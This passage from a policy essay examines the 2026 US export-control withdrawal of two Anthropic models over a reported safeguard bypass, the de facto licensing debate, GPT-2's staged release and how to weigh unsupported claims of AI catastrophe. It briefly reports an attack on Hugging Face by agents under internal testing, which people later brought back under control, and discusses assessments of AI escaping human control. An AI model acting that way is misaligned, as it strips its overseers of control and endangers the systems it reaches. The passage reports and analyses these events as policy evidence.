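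Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He told the committee that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He confirmed that other departments hadn't formally reviewed the letter and said no such review was required.

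### What changed before the models returned

On 26 June the department let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

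Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials, so other developers couldn't learn from the episode how to get their own models restored. It's also unclear whether the order was lifted because the classifier had fixed a fault or because the government had used a safety order to bargain for access.

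The withdrawal lasted about 19 days. If Fable 5 brought $20 billion a year in benefits beyond those of Anthropic's older models, the withdrawal cost the public about $1 billion. The order was then worthwhile only if it lowered the probability of a $100 billion attack by more than one percentage point, which is hard to believe if much weaker models could do the same things. A three-day suspension would have cost about $160 million and might have been long enough to repeat the comparison with weaker models. The government may have had good reason to act before it knew how serious the bypass was, but it had much less reason to keep the models offline once it could have found out.

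No court decided whether the order was lawful. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June to overturn it. According to its lawyers at Spencer Fane, the company dropped the case once access returned. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules on court review of agency action, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers. A government can therefore avoid review by lifting a restriction before a judge rules, then later impose another under the same disputed authority.

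### Whether this amounts to licensing

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. According to Axios, the offices made the request because officials were still building a framework for testing new models. No official published a finding that GPT-5.6 was dangerous.

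OpenAI complied on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) describes a launch limited to around 20 partners, with the government approving each customer. In its announcement, OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and developers. The administration cleared a broad launch on about 8 July.

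Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The full argument is in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The administration decides what standards frontier models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them.
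2. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which showed other developers what it could do to them.
3. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted limits that no law required.
4. The framework is therefore "voluntary" in name only, and works as a licensing system that Congress never approved.

The Center for American Progress is left-leaning, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June. Kessler's testimony is the best evidence for the second step. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's pathway.

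The argument is convincing about the pressure, but an ordinary licence also gives its holder some security, which Anthropic lacked. It had worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but lost the model three days after releasing it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes the system more sharply, calling it arbitrary and the worst version of licensing.

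Transformer also suspects that the administration was punishing Anthropic for their dispute over military uses of Claude. The limits on GPT-5.6 count somewhat against this, because they suggest a wider concern about cyber abilities. If the administration had published its reasons, outsiders could have judged the suspicion properly.

The testing framework is still secret. The administration reportedly finished it in early August, and Conner noted in October that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or who could read it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

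### An accord and a lawsuit

In late September the administration took a much gentler approach. Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

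Outside audits could still be useful if the auditors can publish their findings. But the accord doesn't give the government a lawful way to stop a signatory that fails an audit, so in an emergency officials would presumably turn to export controls again.

On 12 November, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press, 2026). The complaint cites cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems, along with the companies' own warnings. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that the case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and that no court had yet ruled on the allegations.

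The incidents are evidence that the companies have sometimes failed to control their systems. The warnings are weaker evidence, because an executive who says that AI could destroy humanity hasn't shown how likely that is. A freeze on five companies would leave every other developer free to continue.

A lawsuit has advantages over a private letter from an official. If the case gets far enough, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, the companies can answer the allegations, and a judge has to explain the decision.

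### What a reviewable decision needs

People can check a decision to restrict a model only if the government names the harm it fears, lets someone outside the deciding agency examine the evidence, sets a time limit, and states what would lift the restriction. In June, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* asked the Commerce Department what the threat was, what steps would relieve it, and whether other models might have the same weakness.

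A reviewable version of the June order might have read: "Fable 5 may help unskilled users break into well-protected networks, because a reported technique gets past its safeguards. Access is suspended for seven days while CAISI tests whether the technique gives users more help than models already on sale. If it doesn't, the suspension ends. Otherwise, it continues until independent testers can no longer make the technique work reliably, and the department must justify any extension to a judge."

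Each part prevents a particular mistake. Naming the harm stops officials from changing their justification later and shows whether the order would help. The outside check matters most when the agency relies on a report from a company with its own interests, such as Amazon, which is both a partner and a competitor of Anthropic. The time limit makes the government justify an extension, so a restriction can't continue just because nobody ends it. The conditions show the developer what to fix.

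An agreed scale for the severity of bypasses would also help. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass by how far it takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort an attack requires, and how easily others could discover the technique. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score very low on the first criterion. These companies would benefit from a lenient scale, so a government shouldn't adopt theirs without testing it against real cases.

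Officials have serious reasons for secrecy. Publishing a working bypass would teach attackers how to use it, and publishing the questions in a classified benchmark would let developers train their models to score well or badly on it. If the evidence came from a spy inside a foreign intelligence service, publishing it could expose the spy.

This justifies hiding some details, but not the whole decision. Anthropic described the June technique in general terms on the day of the order. The government could publish the feared harm, the deadline and the conditions without explaining how the bypass works. A judge can examine the rest in private, as US courts already do with classified evidence for designating foreign terrorist organisations. The government could also publish a cryptographic hash of its evidence, as Anthropic did for unrepaired software flaws, so it could later prove that it hadn't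 assembled the case after the decision. The testing framework's questions need protection, but the government can publish its rules on which models it covers and how a developer can appeal.

### A legal power to block

On the day it withdrew its models, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, under a statute that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Amodei had proposed such a law, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outside evaluators would test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a deployment if it found an unacceptable risk from those tests. It couldn't use the power for any other purpose, and the law would include protections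 against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

The proposal gives no figure for an unacceptable risk, so two evaluators who agree that a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe could still disagree about whether the government should block it. Newsom's objection that a smaller model may be just as dangerous also applies to the compute threshold.

Free-market critics object to White House vetting in general. The James Madison Institute argues that if a company can't earn revenue from a model until the government approves it, an administration can extract concessions, perhaps including control over what the model can output. The left-leaning Center for American Progress has much the same fear, and imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election.

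Limiting the law to four risks would help, but an official could still use a cyber concern as a pretext. The Center for American Progress would therefore add mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing of weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

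People who want to stop or slow AI development make the opposite objection, that the power comes too late because it applies to deployment. The attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was testing internally, and a regulator that could only block releases would have had no authority over those tests. For a similar reason, the nonprofits are asking in their lawsuit for a halt to development as well as deployment.

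In November Amodei moved some way toward these critics by adding speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the whole frontier, to his principles for legislation. But a power over development would be harder to use well. A regulator can test a finished model when judging its release, but to stop a training run it has to predict what the model will be able to do. It would also need inspectors inside the companies, since outsiders can't see a training run. It would make more errors, so the case for short time limits and quick appeals would be even stronger than for releases.

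## Recognising claims of catastrophe made without evidence

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use the model to deceive others. Nine months later it published the full version, having found little sign of misuse. Whether withholding the model was a mistake depends on what OpenAI knew in February and on what was lost by waiting.

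GPT-2 could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists malicious uses that the company could "imagine", including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. The evidence was mainly the model's output. About half of its samples were reasonable on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical ones. OpenAI didn't estimate how many people would misuse the model, or how much more damage they could do than people who write fake news by hand. It said it was "not sure" that withholding the full model was the right decision, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model.

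OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February, larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between stages it shared the larger versions with outside researchers and watched online forums for signs of misuse. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version it had just released, could change its plan to publish the full model.

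In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at Cornell had found that people gave text from the full GPT-2 model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. Another partner had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) found people discussing misuse online, but no sign that those people could carry it out. The researchers thought media coverage of GPT-2 had prompted the discussion, so the warning may have given people the idea. They acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe.

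### Needless alarm or cheap rehearsal

Many researchers thought from the start that the alarm was needless. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that academics in the field had reacted mostly negatively, and that some saw no reason to withhold the model except to attract media attention. The delay also did little to stop determined people from building similar models. Students at Brown University published one, partly to show that they could, and other developers had released larger models by November.

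Others saw OpenAI's staged release as a useful precaution, and The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended it at the time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes it as an attempt to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI also published a template agreement for sharing models with outside researchers, and several other developers tried similar methods. But a staged release works only if the developer can keep the later stages secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

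OpenAI had only weak evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous, but delaying its full release was still worthwhile because the delay did little harm and taught developers how to withhold a model, which they would need to do later. Such weak evidence would not have justified keeping GPT-2 secret for five years.

A harmless outcome doesn't by itself show that caution was wrong. Suppose an immediate release had a 5% chance of causing $100 million of damage, and a delay would halve that chance at a cost of $2 million. The delay would be worthwhile because it would reduce the expected damage by $2.5 million, even though an immediate release would do no damage 95 times out of 100.

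The outcome is still evidence about the original estimate. If someone thought the true chance of damage was equally likely to be 5% or 50%, a harmless release should raise their confidence in the lower figure from 50% to about 66%. OpenAI gave no figure, so nobody can say how wrong it was. Some of the harms OpenAI listed did occur with later models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI-generated content for scams and fraud as well documented, but reports little systematic data on how common it is.

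### How unsupported claims go wrong

A claim of catastrophe is hard to use if it doesn't include a route to harm. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, as saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". This is evidence of what those people believe, but it doesn't explain how the deaths would happen, so it can't help anyone choose between a better filter, a more secure test environment and a pause. Coxon may have a route in mind, but anyone who repeats the sentence as an argument has to supply one.

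People also report a capability as if it were a harm. MIT Technology Review's 2019 headline *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* is an example. GPT-2 could write fake news, but OpenAI's monitoring had not found anyone using it to do so. For this capability to cause harm, someone would have to want fake news, find GPT-2 more useful than a human writer, and get readers to believe the result.

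A summary can overstate a warning by turning "possible" into "probable" or even "certain". OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, Kahn (2026) wrote in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that by OpenAI's account the model "posed 'critical' cybersecurity risks" under its framework. OpenAI had not yet reached that conclusion, though it did two weeks after the article. Readers can judge the strength of a warning more reliably from its original wording.

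Some arguments involve stakes so large that no evidence could change their conclusions. On Bostrom's 2003 figures for future people, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. Someone who relied on this calculation alone could defend delaying almost any model, for almost any length of time, whatever its test results showed.

A forecast without a date can never be proved wrong, because the event might still happen. Solaiman and colleagues warned in 2019 that someone would eventually build an easy-to-use public tool for producing synthetic text at scale, which unskilled people could misuse. They called this a substantial threat but said its timing was hard to predict. That was honest, but it gave nobody a way to judge how urgently to prepare. A dated forecast, such as "more likely than not by the end of 2022", would have been more useful, even if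 it had turned out to be wrong.

Sometimes only the person making the claim can see the evidence. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it could not safely publish most of the software flaws the model had found. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz still accepts the company's word because it had demonstrated numerous bugs in public and won the cooperation of the largest technology and security firms, and because a false claim would quickly have backfired. These are good reasons, especially since firms such as Apple and Microsoft could check the flaws reported in their own products. The US government gave outsiders no such way to check the basis for its June order against Anthropic.

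Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI's concern about GPT-2 was highly reasonable at the time, though the company was acting out of general caution because it did not know what the model could do.

### Claims that delay would be catastrophic

Arguments for speed can have the same faults. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 for fear of losing ground to China, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an article from The Conversation. Losing a lead is harmful only if China would use its advantage to do damage. It might use better AI to break into American power grids, for example, or to win a war over Taiwan. Both are serious possibilities, but they require different defences, and a six-week delay might affect one much more than the other.

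Claims about cures also need a probability. Amodei forecasts that AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. His story shows that a delay of a few years can be fatal, but it is not evidence that a particular AI system would bring a cure sooner.

Someone who multiplies yearly deaths from disease by the length of a pause is treating Amodei's "could" as a certainty. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI would deliver the cures on his schedule, and that a six-month pause would delay them by only two months because clinical trials take up much of the time. The expected number of deaths from the pause is then one-fifteenth of the total from that multiplication.

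Arguments against delay can also cite stakes so large that they outweigh the evidence. On Bostrom's 2003 figures, if a week of safety tests delayed the settlement of other galaxies by a week, about six quintillion potential lives would be lost. Someone who quoted only that number, and left out Bostrom's conclusion that safety matters far more than speed, could make any safety test look indefensible.

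### Hype, regulatory capture and strategic retreat

Critics often answer a company's warning by questioning its motives. Those who call it hype argue that frightening claims advertise a powerful product. Trent calls existential risk Anthropic's "marketing department", and Quartz observed that a January 2026 essay by Amodei read partly as a positioning statement.

Regulatory capture is when a company gets regulators to serve its interests rather than the public's. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that Anthropic was using fear to get rules that it could easily follow but start-ups could not. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026)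 reports a similar charge from September 2026, when the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, of making a case to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

The article in EconoTimes suggests that a coordinated slowdown could be a strategic retreat. A slowdown could delay stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. A pause could also give companies an excuse if their models stopped improving. The last suggestion fits the evidence poorly, because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem that same month.

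Some critics accept the danger but don't trust the companies to manage it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects to letting the industry police itself while Anthropic leads the race. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a newsletter about the essay, he notes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He adds that bank inspectors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas the outside evaluators Amodei proposed could not. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but wouldn't leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

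Anthropic has replied to several of these charges. Its co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's accusation "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) defended speaking honestly about both risks and benefits. Kahn reports that Amodei said in August 2026 that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or apply only to the most advanced models.

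This is a good reply to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, and anyone can check it by reading the bills. It is a weaker reply when it comes to larger rivals. According to Berkowitz, Anthropic's head of public policy also called for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China. That would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, though it might be a good policy anyway.

The companies have also given up revenue. According to The Decoder, Anthropic refuses to do business with firms linked to the Chinese state. Anthropic also kept Mythos Preview from most customers, and OpenAI paused some of its training. A company that warned only for publicity would be less likely to make such sacrifices. But the sacrifices have been small compared with what the companies stand to gain, and some also brought benefits, such as better security.

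A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't refute it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A company that profits from warning about danger would do so 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 60% of the time if it weren't. Its warning should raise the probability of danger only from 10% to about 14%. Suppose an observer with nothing to gain would also warn 90% of the time about a dangerous model, but only 5% of the time about a safe one. That observer's warning should raise the probability from 10% to about 67%.

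So a bad motive can make a company's claim nearly useless as evidence, but it can't lower the probability below the initial 10%. Motive also doesn't affect evidence that others can reproduce. If independent testers watch a model break into a network, the company's financial interests don't change whether the attack worked. The people who accuse Anthropic have interests too. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and investors can profit from lighter regulation.

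### How much evidence policy should wait for

Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in 2024 that AI risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that such a standard can keep governments from ever getting the evidence. Developers know the most about their own systems and can choose what to disclose. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and an unprecedented disaster produces no data until it happens.

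Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. They also note that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed industry ties. As with Anthropic's warnings, this is a reason to check the case for high standards, but it doesn't refute that case.

Casper and colleagues' most useful distinction is between rules about what developers may do and rules about how they do it. They call the first kind substantive regulation, and a ban on releasing certain models is an example. The second kind, process regulation, includes registering advanced models with the government, commissioning outside risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because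 those rules produce evidence. They list 15 process measures, none of which requires the government to decide first which risk is most serious.

Suppose these measures cost developers $100 million a year and discovering a real danger a year earlier would save $5 billion. The measures are then worthwhile if they have more than a 2% chance each year of leading to such a discovery. A one-year ban costing $20 billion would need much stronger evidence.

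In July 2025, Bommasani and many of the same researchers set out a fuller position, which is closer to Casper's than the original dispute suggests. They acknowledge that industries have used demands for evidence to justify inaction. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require more public disclosure, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also recommend deciding in advance which evidence should trigger which response. Officials who disagree about whether a dangerous ability will arrive in 2027 or 2035 can still agree on what to do when a test detects it.

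Neither group resolves the hardest case, in which a costly restriction might be necessary before good evidence is available. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence as robust for AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities, but much of the evidence on other risks comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

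Evidence also goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues drew on work published before December 2025, and concluded that AI systems at that time lacked the abilities to escape human control in a way that left people no clear means of regaining it. The attack on Hugging Face came seven months later. People regained control of the agents, so the incident doesn't contradict the conclusion, but a government relying on the assessment would have needed to update it within the year.

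### False alarms and missed warnings

Anyone who sets a lower threshold for action will have more false alarms, in which they act against a danger that doesn't exist, and fewer missed warnings, in which they fail to act against a real one.

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a $50 billion loss if the danger is real. It is worth taking whenever the probability of danger is above 2%. If a government takes it in 100 cases where the probability is 5%, it should expect 95 false alarms. It should also expect to spend $100 billion and prevent $250 billion of losses, so acting is right even though most of the alarms are false. If the precaution cost $10 billion, the probability would have to be above 20% to justify it, and the government should not take it in any of the 100 cases.

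This calculation leaves out the effect of false alarms on credibility. Suppose that each false alarm makes the public 5% less likely to act on the next warning. A cautious agency catches 95% of real dangers but raises 20 false alarms before each one. A stricter agency catches 80% but raises only four. The cautious agency then has a 34% chance of both catching the next real danger and getting the public to act, compared with 65% for the stricter one. If each false alarm made the public only 1% less likely to act, the two agencies would do about equally well, at 78% and 77%.

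Credibility matters most to people who need others to act. A developer that pauses its own training run doesn't have to persuade the public, so it can reasonably act on weaker evidence than it would need to call for the whole industry to stop. OpenAI could have staged the release of GPT-2 more quietly, but outsiders would then have learned less from it.

People who give warnings can also protect their credibility by stating a probability and publicly withdrawing the warning if the evidence changes. Someone who gave each of 20 dangers a 5% chance may have been right even if none of them happens. If they had called each danger "imminent", listeners would have good reason to ignore their next warning.

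Missed warnings can damage credibility too, but usually only after the disaster. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth launch.

### A checklist

The table lists ten questions to ask about any claim of catastrophe, applied to one that Sacks made in August 2026 in response to Amodei's support for regulation. Kahn reports that Sacks wrote that an AI regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the US relative to China, "which will not adopt the same constraints".

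| Question | Sacks's claim |
|---|---|
| What is the harm, and how would it happen? | Approval delays US models, and China catches up. He doesn't say what harm would follow. |
| Has the harm happened, or only something that could lead to it? | Neither has happened. In June and July, the government kept Fable 5 offline for 19 days and limited GPT-5.6 for about 12. |
| How likely is it? | He gives no probability. |
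| By when? | He gives no date or length for the queues. |
| What would happen otherwise? | He assumes that China will stay less constrained. Casper and colleagues found that China already required developers to register models, though that is much lighter than testing each one for catastrophic risks. |
| How much would the proposed action change the risk? | Having no regulator would avoid the queues, but so might a deadline for reviews. Kahn suggests that the government could also exempt national security models, though he thinks this is probably a bad idea. |
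| Can outsiders check the evidence? | Partly. They can measure review times and compare US and Chinese models. |
| What would show that the claim is wrong? | He doesn't say. Fast reviews with no loss of the US lead would count against it. |
| Who gains if people believe it? | AI companies and their investors, who would face fewer rules. |
| Would the same reasoning support the opposite conclusion? | Yes. Someone could argue just as easily that an unregulated model might cause a disaster, without giving a probability or a date. |

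The size of the US lead provides some of the missing information. If the lead is 6 to 12 months, as Amodei estimates, a 19-day wait would use up between 5% and 10% of it. This is probably an overestimate, because a developer can keep working on its next model while officials review the last one. Each release would then be 19 days late, but the delays would not add up across models. The developer would still lose some revenue and chances to learn from users.

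Sacks's claim is much stronger against a regulator that takes six months, or one that stops developers from working while they wait, so it is a good argument for strict deadlines and for letting research continue during a review. To show that the US shouldn't have a regulator at all, he would need evidence that even short reviews would make the country lose its lead, and that losing it would do more harm than the dangerous releases a regulator could prevent.
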